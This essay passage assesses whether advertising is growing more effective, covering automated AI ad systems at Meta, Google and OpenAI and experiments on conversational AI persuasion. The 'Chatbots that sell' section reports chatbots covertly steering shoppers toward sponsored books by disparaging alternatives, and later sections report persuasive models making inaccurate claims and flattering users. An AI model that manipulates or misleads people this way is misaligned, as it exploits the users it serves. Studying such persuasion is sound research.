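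Younger's *Zuck Says AI Will Make Advertising So Good Its Share of GDP* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors in 2025 that AI would make advertising "a meaningfully larger share of global GDP". The share has grown as he predicted, but there are possible reasons other than AI improving ads. According to Axios, brands have advertised more since the pandemic to justify higher prices, and established firms fear new competitors that AI makes easier to launch. Millions of small businesses that could never have afforded television ads can now buy ads online, and Chinese exporters are advertising heavily abroad. WPP Media also credits the boom in AI investment, which has little to do with how well ads work.

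Some of the growth in advertising revenue may be spending that was previously counted as something else. An online shop pays Google or Meta to bring in customers whom a high-street shop would have attracted by paying rent. Food brands that once paid supermarkets for better shelf space now buy ads on the supermarkets' websites. Advertising revenue then rises even if firms spend no more than before on reaching customers. Axios also reports that better measurement has made advertisers more confident. If so, part of the increase could come from measurement methods that credit ads with purchases people would have made anyway.

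Spending is also a poor measure of how many ads people see, because the price of ads changes. Silk and Berndt quote an estimate that American advertisers' spending in 1957 bought at least two and a half times as much exposure as in 1929. Between the early 1980s and 2006, McCann-Erickson's two indices of the price of reaching an audience rose 48% and 70% more than prices in the economy as a whole. A dollar of advertising spending therefore bought less exposure in 2006 than in 1983, even after adjusting for inflation. Official price data for digital ads start only in 2010, so nobody can extend this comparison reliably through the years when online advertising took over.

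### Click rates since 1994

In October 1994 the website HotWired ran some of the first banner ads. About 44% of the people who saw AT&T's banner reportedly clicked it. By about 2000, fewer than 1% of viewers clicked a typical banner, and in the 2010s rates of around 0.1% were normal.

Click rates collapsed even as targeting improved, which suggests that advertisers lost ground to their audience, at least for each banner shown. Novelty explains much of the early drop, since in 1994 many people had never seen a banner and wanted to know what it did. Websites also added more ads per page, often in places few people look, which lowered the average. Total clicks probably still rose, because there were so few banners in 1994 that their number has likely grown more than 400-fold. Google's experiments are better evidence that people learn to ignore ads.

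The data on click rates are poor. The 1994 figure describes one ad on one site, and later averages come from ad-serving companies with different clients and different rules for removing clicks by bots. Accidental taps on phones also inflate the rate. Search ads, which people see when they are already looking for something, commonly get clicks from several percent of viewers, so the average rate for all online ads can rise just because money moves from banners to search. Most importantly, many banner advertisers no longer aim for clicks, and in the Google display experiments, ads raised site visits when click rates were already tiny.

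### Blocking ads and paying to avoid them

An ad blocker is software that stops a web page from loading its ads. A 2015 report by PageFair and Adobe estimated that 198 million people used one, and a later count in the same series put the number at about 900 million in 2023. The rise suggests that people are not finding ads more useful or entertaining. But people also install blockers to load pages faster, save mobile data or stop websites from tracking them, and some browsers block ads by default.

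The counts are also uncertain. The later total includes phones, which the 2015 total largely missed. PageFair had an interest in showing that the problem was large, because its business was helping websites recover revenue lost to blockers. Blockers do little against ads inside phone apps, where people now spend much of their time online, so the number of users doesn't measure the share of ads avoided. It doesn't measure advertisers' losses either, since people who install a blocker may be those who seldom responded to ads.

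Subscriptions let people pay to avoid ads. YouTube announced 50 million subscribers to its ad-free music and video plans in 2021 and 125 million in 2025, including people on free trials. These figures count accounts reliably, but some subscribers mainly want music or to download videos. A company can also gain subscribers by showing more ads to everyone else, as Pandora did in its experiments.

Many other viewers have accepted ads to save a few dollars a month. Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with ads in 2022, and in 2024 Amazon began showing ads to Prime Video customers unless they paid extra. Audiences receive cheap or free content in exchange for their attention, and the value of that content seems to be growing. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, treat this exchange as barter. They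 estimate that counting free content, including free AI services, would raise annual US GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points for 1929 to 1995 and by 0.22 points for 2022 to 2025.

### Ads seen per person

Estimating advertising's total influence from the effect of one exposure requires knowing how many ads each person sees, but that is the worst-measured figure of all. The news and reference site 1440 says that the average American is exposed to about 5,000 ads a day. In the 1960s, a survey that Raymond Bauer helped run asked Americans to count the ads they noticed, and they counted about 76 a day. The two figures can't be compared directly, because people notice only a fraction of the ads within sight, and some counts include every logo and package on a shelf.

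The claim that Americans see 5,000 paid ads a day is hard to believe, given what advertisers spend. If advertisers spend $1,500 a year on each American, three times the older figure of $500 that the World Bank reports, 5,000 ads a day would cost them about 82 cents per thousand. Only the cheapest online banners sell for so little. At an average of $10 per thousand, the same money would buy about 410 ads a day.

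People probably see more ads than they did in the 1960s, because phones show them ads at times when they used to see none. No consistent data series seems to measure the increase. To build one, researchers would have to record what appears on the screens of the same kinds of people every year, and count street and television ads by a fixed rule.

### Trust in advertisers

Both Packard and Bauer thought the public was growing more sceptical. Since the 1970s the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of people in various jobs, and about one in ten has consistently given advertising practitioners a high rating. This is evidence that advertisers have not been winning people over. It is weaker evidence that each generation has not become warier, because the rating started so low that it had little room to fall.

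Gallup's data are better than most of the other data here because the question has stayed much the same for decades. But they measure opinions of the people who make ads, and distrust may not protect anyone from advertising. If Krugman was right about trivial purchases, a brand can become familiar even to people who say advertisers lie.

The table gives the earliest and latest values for each measure and the direction in which it points.

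| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Are advertisers gaining? | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term elasticity | 0.22 (1984) | 0.0008 after correction, 0.02 from high-powered studies only (2025) | Unclear, because better methods explain most of the fall | Fair for the level, poor for the trend |
| US advertising as a share of GDP | 2.1% (1940), 2.3–2.5% (2000) | Below 2% (2014) | No sign of it | Fair, but definitions change |
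| Global advertising as a share of GDP | Last peak in 2000 | About 1%, the highest in at least two decades (2026) | Possibly, but AI investment and new kinds of advertiser also raise it | Fair, from one company's estimates since 1999 |
| Banner click rate | 44% (one ad, 1994) | About 0.1% (2010s) | No, for each ad shown | Poor |
| People using ad blockers | 198 million (2015) | About 900 million (2023) | No, but the reasons for blocking vary | Poor |
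| YouTube's ad-free subscribers | 50 million (2021) | 125 million (2025) | No, but subscribers also pay for other features | Good count, mixed motives |
| Ads per person per day | About 76 noticed (1960s) | "5,000" exposures (2020s) | Unknown | Very poor |
| Americans who rate advertising practitioners' honesty highly | About one in ten (1970s) | About one in ten (2020s) | Neither side is | Good, but measures opinions of people, not the effect of ads |

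## Generative AI in making, buying and targeting ads

Zuckerberg has forecast that AI will increase advertising's share of the economy. That could happen if AI makes each ad more persuasive, or if it makes campaigns so cheap and easy to run that firms buy more of them. By late 2026 Meta, Google and OpenAI were all selling campaigns in which software makes much of the ad, chooses who sees it and reallocates the budget.

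Meta's automated ad tools are called Advantage+. Google's best-known version is Performance Max, which places ads in search results, on YouTube, in Gmail and elsewhere from a single campaign. AI Max, a newer option for Google's search ads, shows ads on searches the advertiser never listed and can rewrite the ad text to fit. OpenAI sells ads inside its chatbot, ChatGPT.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that spending through Meta's fully automated ad tools had reached an annual rate of more than $60 billion, about 30% of the company's ad revenue at the time. These figures show that advertisers use the tools, but not that the ads have become more persuasive. Meta showed 10% more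 ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which together account for nearly all the growth. Prices rise when ads work better, but also when more advertisers bid for the same space.

### One ad in an automated campaign

Suppose a shop wants to sell a new rope toy for dogs. Meta's software can do nearly everything once the owner picks a goal (sales), a budget of $100 a day and a country, and connects the shop's product pages.

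Generative AI tools first turn a product's photo and description into ads with different backgrounds, headlines and text. When Meta launched Advantage+ in August 2022, it could already test up to 150 combinations, according to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026). Five pictures, five texts and six headlines would make 150. Meta's newer tools also change a video's sound, length, captions or final scene, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Google's Asset Studio does similar work from a marketing brief, brand guidelines and the advertiser's website, according to the company's *Asset Studio is entering a new era of AI-powered creativity* (2026).

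When someone opens Instagram, a Meta system called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands before the page loads. Another model ranks those, and an auction picks one. A shop's owner doesn't choose where an ad appears or which picture or video it uses, so one dog owner may see the shop's rope toy in a video between friends' stories, while another sees a still picture on Facebook.

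The software tests the variants while it sells the toy. An ordinary A/B test gives each variant a fixed share of the audience until the end, but an automated campaign soon shows the better sellers more often. This wastes fewer showings on bad ads, but the campaign learns less about the ads it drops. If 0.5% of viewers buy the toy, 600 showings of a variant should bring three sales on average. Even if all 150 variants are equally good, about seven will have sold nothing by then, purely by chance. Meta's models reduce this problem by learning from similar ads as well as from each variant's own sales.

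In June 2026 Meta announced a tool that joins these steps into a loop. It identifies which of a brand's ads are working, generates new ones based on them and tests those, according to *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta offered it first to selected advertisers. In October Meta expanded what its business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers, can do. The assistant can make parts of an ad, update the targeting and change the budget, taking into account what the advertiser tried in earlier months, according to *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026). The rope toy's owner could now run a campaign by chatting with the assistant.

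### What people still decide

People still set the goal, the budget and the brand's rules. Under Meta's plan, advertisers supply only context and guidance, according to Hale in TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026). According to Rijo, location and minimum age are the only firm limits on who sees an Advantage+ ad, and Meta treats any other audience settings as suggestions. The advertiser also has to hand over the campaign's budget, audience and placements together. If the owner of the dog-toy shop excludes a single placement, the campaign no longer counts as Advantage+.

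Meta has removed some controls. In January 2025 it stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed interests, and said that campaigns performed 22% better without these exclusions. It is also retiring its older automated campaigns, which let a shop cap the share of its budget that went to existing customers. Rijo reports that the new structure has no equivalent. The cap matters because existing customers often buy without an ad, as eBay found.

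By default, the software optimizes for the most recorded purchases within the budget, whether or not the ads cause them or the buyers later regret them. Since 2025, Meta has also offered a setting called incremental attribution, which optimizes for purchases that a model estimates the ad caused. This is closer to what an advertiser needs, but the estimates can only be as good as the holdout tests they are based on.

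Google's advertisers had complained for years that they couldn't see or control where Performance Max spent their money. Google has recently given them back a little control. In August 2026 it was testing a way for them to prioritize some of its channels over others, and it began reporting on the product titles that its AI writes.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reported that ChatGPT's ads had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. That is roughly $1 a year for each weekly user and about 0.4% of Meta's ad revenue.

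A chatbot can draw on a whole conversation to choose an ad, rather than the few typed words a search engine mostly responds to. OpenAI uses a customized language model to interpret what a person wants over several messages, run the auction and place the ad, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). For example, if someone asks how to stop a puppy chewing shoes and mentions a small flat and a tight budget, an ad for a cheap rope toy would suit all three facts, though the person never searched for a toy.

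OpenAI quickly copied the rest of the automated campaign. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that from early August advertisers could run campaigns optimized for clicks likely to lead to a conversion, although OpenAI still charges by the click. Automated bidding followed later that month. In September OpenAI announced ads made from written prompts and a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a person who clicks an ad can talk to the business's own chatbot, as OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes. In October it gave itself authority to change an advertiser's headlines, resize pictures, translate text and choose which page the ad links to. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) predicted that the change would unnerve some advertisers.

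Others doubted that the ads worked. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing. These complaints are anecdotes, but the revenue figure is no better as evidence, since firms often try a new medium before they know whether it pays. People who ask a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy are close to a decision. An ad may sway them, or they may have been about to choose that brand anyway. In October OpenAI expanded its measurement tools and its partnerships with companies that assign credit for sales, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Assigning credit won't show whether the ads caused the sales unless OpenAI also withholds ads from a random group.

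### Do AI-made ads get more clicks?

The largest independent comparison of AI-made and human-made ads uses data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that makes pictures and captions from written instructions. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-made and human-made pictures that the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. The sample included 4,633 ads by 202 advertisers, which Taboola had shown about 370 million times. Taboola's software chose who saw each ad instead of assigning viewers at random, although it has less personal data to work with than Meta's.

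The AI-made pictures did about as well as the human-made ones and cost far less to make. Their overall click-through rate was higher, at 0.76% against 0.65%, but campaigns with high click rates showed more AI pictures. Within matched groups, the best estimate was that AI pictures got 7% fewer clicks, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. Marketing-Interactive reports that they did not reduce later conversions.

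Raters judged more than 45% of the AI pictures to be definitely or probably human-made, and those pictures got significantly more clicks than human-made ads. AI pictures that looked artificial did no better than human-made ones. Raters were more likely to suspect AI when a picture had strong colours and less likely when it had a large face, even though AI pictures tend to have larger faces. However, nobody randomly assigned how artificial a picture looked, so the pictures that passed as human-made may simply have been better pictures. The image model, Stable Diffusion 2, is also long out of date. *AI in disguise*, a set of conference slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, reports that pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

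In a second study, described in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025), Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose compared ads by human experts, the same ads modified by AI, and ads made by AI from scratch. In a field test on Google's display network, the ads made from scratch got 19% more clicks than the experts' ads, while the modified ones did no better. The test was small, at 105,999 showings according to Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025), a vendor's blog post. If 1% of viewers clicked, a reliable test of a 19% difference would need about 132,000 showings, or 44,000 for each kind of ad. The real gain is therefore probably smaller than 19%. Google's software also normally picks the viewers in such campaigns, so the three kinds of ad may have reached different people.

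Newer systems learn which pictures get clicks instead of just generating plausible ones. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, a generator proposes pictures, one model predicts their click rates and another predicts whether the brand would accept them. The system then chooses the next pictures to try partly for how much it can learn from them. In a live campaign for an outdoor activities company, its pictures got a higher average click-through rate than those by human designers or by an AI model trained only to make attractive ones, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026). University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) similarly reports that image models trained for advertising goals often beat conventional ads. Taboola's generator, which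 lacked this kind of training, only matched human work, so the training may account for much of the advantage, though one campaign for one company can't establish that.

The experiment with the most careful random assignment found no overall advantage for human-AI teams. For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), researchers randomly paired people with another person or an AI agent to make ads, then ran 2,000 of the ads on X, chosen from the whole range of predicted quality. The test used 400 campaigns in separate areas, each comparing five ads, according to *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025). The ads promoted a document, and the researchers measured clicks and how much of the document people viewed. Over about five million showings, ads by human-AI teams did about as well as ads by two people.

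The gap is also small for text tailored to personality. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), which was a study rather than a live campaign, participants chose ads written by a language model over human-written ones 51.14% of the time. None of these experiments measured extra sales. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that AI makes ads about as good as a typical professional's, and perhaps better when it learns from results.

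### Labels on AI-made ads

Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of disclosing AI's role in an ad. In the field test, the label cut the click-through rate by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If that figure compares the same ad with and without a label, a labelled AI ad would get almost a fifth fewer clicks than an unlabelled human one, instead of 19% more. The effect matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires markings on some AI-made content.

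Labels don't always weaken a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policy persuaded people about equally well whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. But the participants read the message whatever its label, whereas someone scrolling past an ad can use the label as a reason not to look. Buyers also have a better reason to care whether AI made a picture than whether it wrote an argument, because an AI-made picture of a rope toy may not show what will arrive in the post, while an argument for a policy is equally good whoever wrote it.

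Advertisers therefore have a reason to avoid labels when they can. Software that selects for clicks will also tend to favour AI pictures that people mistake for photographs, even if nobody intends to deceive. The 31.5% may shrink, though, if most ads eventually carry labels and people learn to ignore them.

### Claims of higher returns

Meta claims larger benefits than the independent studies find. When it launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual campaigns in 15 A/B tests. In 2025 it claimed a 22% higher return on ad spending, according to PPC Land's *Meta announces generative AI advances for advertisers at Cannes Lions* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* reports that Meta also credits the assistant with a 12% lower cost per result. This last figure is weak evidence if it only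 compares firms' results before and after they used the assistant, because firms may seek help during an unusually bad month and would have recovered without it.

The 12% from the A/B tests is better evidence, but an automated campaign can win Meta's A/B tests by finding more people who would have bought anyway. Gordon and colleagues' Facebook experiments show that such errors can be much larger than the ads' real effect. However, Wernerfelt and colleagues showed that Meta's purchase data do help it win extra customers, so part of the 12% is probably real.

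In June 2026 Meta also reported that advertisers get $4.13 in sales for every dollar they spend with it. PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) points out that this is an average over more than a million campaigns in very different industries. Even if the ads caused every one of those sales, a shop would need to keep about 24 cents of each sales dollar, before paying for the ads, to break even. A shop that keeps 15 cents would lose 38 cents on each dollar of advertising.

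An advertiser could run a fairer test by randomly dividing its possible customers in half, giving one half an automated campaign and the other a hand-built one, and counting every purchase in each half, whether or not it was linked to an ad. The test wouldn't need a group without ads to compare the campaigns, but it would need a lot of people. If 1% would buy without ads, and the hand-built campaign raises that to 1.08% and the automated one to 1.10%, the sample-size formula for online tests gives about 4.3 million people in each half, far more than most shops can reach.

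### Whether traffic or ideas limit testing

AI has made it much cheaper to produce a variant, but has not made it cheaper to find out how well that variant sells. For rare events such as purchases, the sample-size formula reduces to a simple rule:

purchases needed per variant = 16 ÷ (difference to detect)²

Detecting a 20% difference therefore takes about 400 purchases per variant. The table is based on an assumed advertising cost of $20 per purchase. The figures for hand-made campaigns and for the time and cost of making a variant are rough estimates.

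| | Hand-made online campaign, mid-2010s | Automated campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants per campaign | 2 to 10 | 150 or more |
| Time to make a variant | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes |
| Cost of making a variant | $20 to several hundred dollars | Close to zero |
| Purchases needed to test a variant | About 400 | About 400 |
| Advertising needed to test a variant | About $8,000 | About $8,000 |

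With $100 a day in ad spending, the shop sells five rope toys a day and needs 80 days to test one variant. Testing all 150 would take about 33 years, so traffic is already the limit for a shop this size. An advertiser that spends $10 million a month could test about 1,250 variants a month at the same standard, so it may still be short of good ideas.

A small advertiser can get around the limit by counting clicks instead of purchases, though clicks are a poorer guide to sales. It can also test variants that differ more. If one variant sells twice as well as another, the advertiser can tell after the weaker one has produced about two dozen purchases, but it may never detect the effect of small differences in wording. DeFazio (2026), in *Meta Ads*, accordingly advises advertisers to vary their offers, formats, messages and presenters rather than just make more ads. The advice is relevant to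 generative AI because 150 variants made from one product page are likely to resemble each other, which makes very large differences in their effects less likely.

The advertiser can also let a model predict which variants will sell, as Meta's software does. As with forecasts from brain scans, the gain depends on how closely the predictions correlate with real performance. If the variants' effects follow a bell curve, picking the variant a model ranks highest out of 150 untested ones beats picking the winner of a perfect test of 10 only when that correlation is above about 0.58. Nobody outside the platforms seems to know how high the correlation is.

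The platform has far more data to learn from than any of its advertisers. At $20 a purchase, Meta's ad revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would correspond to about three billion purchases, enough to test nearly eight million variants at the 20% standard. The real number is lower because many ads don't aim at purchases, but it is probably still much larger than the 60,000 tests a year that Capital One reportedly ran around 2000. Viewers are also becoming more expensive to reach, at least on Meta, where the price of an ad rose 14% in a year.

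## Experiments with AI systems that persuade in conversation

An automated campaign can try 150 variants of an ad, but none of them can reply to a customer. A dog owner who thinks a rope toy would last her terrier ten minutes scrolls past, and the shop never learns why. A chatbot can ask what kind of dog she has and respond to her objection, perhaps by describing a thicker rope or offering a refund. Jones and Bergen (2024) list several such advantages in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. A language model can gather information by asking questions, hold back an argument until it fits the person, and control which options the person considers. Each conversation also quickly shows which arguments work, and developers can use that feedback to train the next version. But Jones and Bergen note that advertisers and campaigners have been refining persuasion for a long time,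 so a language model may add very little to what people can already do.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much conversation adds to AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, some British adults read a 200-word political message by one of OpenAI's models, while others chatted with the same model. Chatting moved opinions 41% more than the message did for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points on a 100-point scale. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. But an experiment with a few hundred people per group could easily miss a three-point difference. The 2025 experiments had nearly 77,000 participants in all, so conversation probably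 does help.

### Chatbots that sell

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) was among the first papers to show that a chatbot could shift what consumers prefer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test, run in January and February 2026, in which 2,012 American e-book readers were asked to pick a book from a catalogue of nearly 5,500. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing without regard to sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

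Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest chatted with one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were sponsored, with zero for people who reported no bias.

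| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

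Chatting with a model made little difference until the researchers told it to sell, and then all five models were about equally effective. They often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and blandly, while sponsored books got about 67 more words each. The more a model disparaged the alternatives, the more often the conversation ended with a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the models' tactics.

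The jump from 22% to 61% is much larger than any gain from an ordinary ad, but these shoppers didn't much care which book they got. They could keep their book or take $1 instead, and only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the chatbots changed which book people chose without detectably changing how many wanted one. If 35% of shoppers keep their book, whether or not it is sponsored, the sponsors' sales per 100 shoppers rise from about 8 to 21 while total sales stay at 35. The sponsors' gain then comes entirely from other sellers, as with the two soft-drink makers who win customers from each other.

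In a field test at an online retailer, a chatbot also raised total spending. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a cross-border shopping platform that gave randomly chosen customers an AI chatbot to answer questions before they bought. The experiments ran between September 2023 and June 2024, and the chatbot raised spending by 16.3%. Returns and customer ratings did not get worse, which suggests that people were not buying things they soon regretted. But the control group had no live help, so the 16.3% includes the value of being able to ask questions at all. New and infrequent customers gained most from the platform's AI tools. Using AI to write the platform's advertising had no detectable effect on sales.

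### Labels and warnings

In the book experiment, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower when those books were labelled "Sponsored", but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had an effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points lower to one point higher. The labelled and unlabelled groups were also recruited separately, some weeks apart, which makes the comparison less certain. More than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

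The content of a label seems to matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two notices shown before chats about public policy, with about 500 people in each group. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people made it less persuasive. A label that only identified it as AI gave people little new information, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warnings that a chatbot tended to flatter its users made them trust it less but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

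One reason the results differ may be that people talking about politics have opinions to defend. Someone picking a free book does not, and Krugman thought most television viewers were in a similar position. A notice about persuasive intent also doesn't cover chatbots that influence people without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade.

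Practice may protect people better than labels. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants first played the part of a language model being trained. They were then less likely to give in when an AI system asked for a donation, requested a payment or recommended a hotel.

### Language models against paid persuaders

Early comparisons found AI and humans about equally persuasive. That was the overall result of *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), which combined 121 experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and four of the seven tested single written messages by models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the average is weak evidence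 about conversations with newer models.

Human persuaders may also do poorly because they have no reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid them for persuading successfully. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A human or an AI system chatted with each participant, arguing for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The table gives the share of correct answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AI persuader.

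| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but by the tenth the gap was only about four points. Claude became significantly less persuasive only when it argued for wrong answers. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same drop did not appear with human persuaders, which suggests that it didn't happen just because people who knew more needed less advice. Quiz takers learned within ten questions to discount a persuader that misled them.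 A shopper might take much longer, because nobody tells her when she would have enjoyed a book she turned down more than the one she bought.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test between October 2025 and May 2026. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The AI systems were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares participants' opinion shifts with those of people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

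| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers, paid £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

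The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After using it, they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it was limited to their message length and pace, about 55 words and a minute and a half per message.

Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were which. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from saying more in the time available, rather than from finding a hidden way to influence each person.

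In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In *Import AI 462*, a newsletter issue from June 2026, Clark called the findings definitive and thought that leaving such systems to the market would make advertising far more effective. The earlier version of the paper that Clark discussed reported that the AI led the canvassers by 10.8 pence, and the revised version reports a lead of 14.7 pence. Either lead is impressive, but the participants were giving away money they had only just received.

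### What still makes models more persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect on opinions.

| Change | Models | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, with identical later training | Open models such as Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 | 1.8 |
| Ten times the computing power, with the developers' own later training | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and others | 0.3, not clearly above zero |
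| A newer version of a model of the same size | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies | Llama 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | Most models | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | Most models | 0.4 |

Among the models that companies release, size alone seems to have only a weak effect on persuasiveness. How developers train a model after its first, general stage matters more. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one by as much as the researchers' trend would predict from more than 100 times the computing power.

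Choosing among a chatbot's replies resembles the search for a winning ad. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for the leading models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter, as when a shop's 150 ads all come from one product page.

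Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models more persuasive by rewarding them for success. They trained and scored the models in environments built from records of people persuading each other, so the gains may be smaller with live listeners.

Personal information added less than a point however the researchers used it, including when they trained the models on people's age, politics and stated reasons. Tailoring may still matter, because people reveal their objections as they talk and every version of the chatbot could already adapt to them. Knowing in advance that someone is an introvert may help an ad, which has only one chance to suit the person, more than it helps a chatbot.

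Giving people more information still makes an AI more persuasive, but reading speed limits how much they can take in. If the number of claims explains the whole gap between the limited and unlimited AI in 2026, each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Doubling the claims again in the same style would raise that to 16 minutes, longer than the typical conversation lasted. Models could make each claim shorter or choose better ones, but they have probably already gained most of the advantage of writing quickly.

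More persuasive models were often less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one, and instructions to use facts also lowered accuracy. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a Llama model became no more persuasive when researchers told it to make things up. Sellers therefore have no strong reason to want false claims, but training a system only on sales would do little to discourage them.

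### From opinions to purchases

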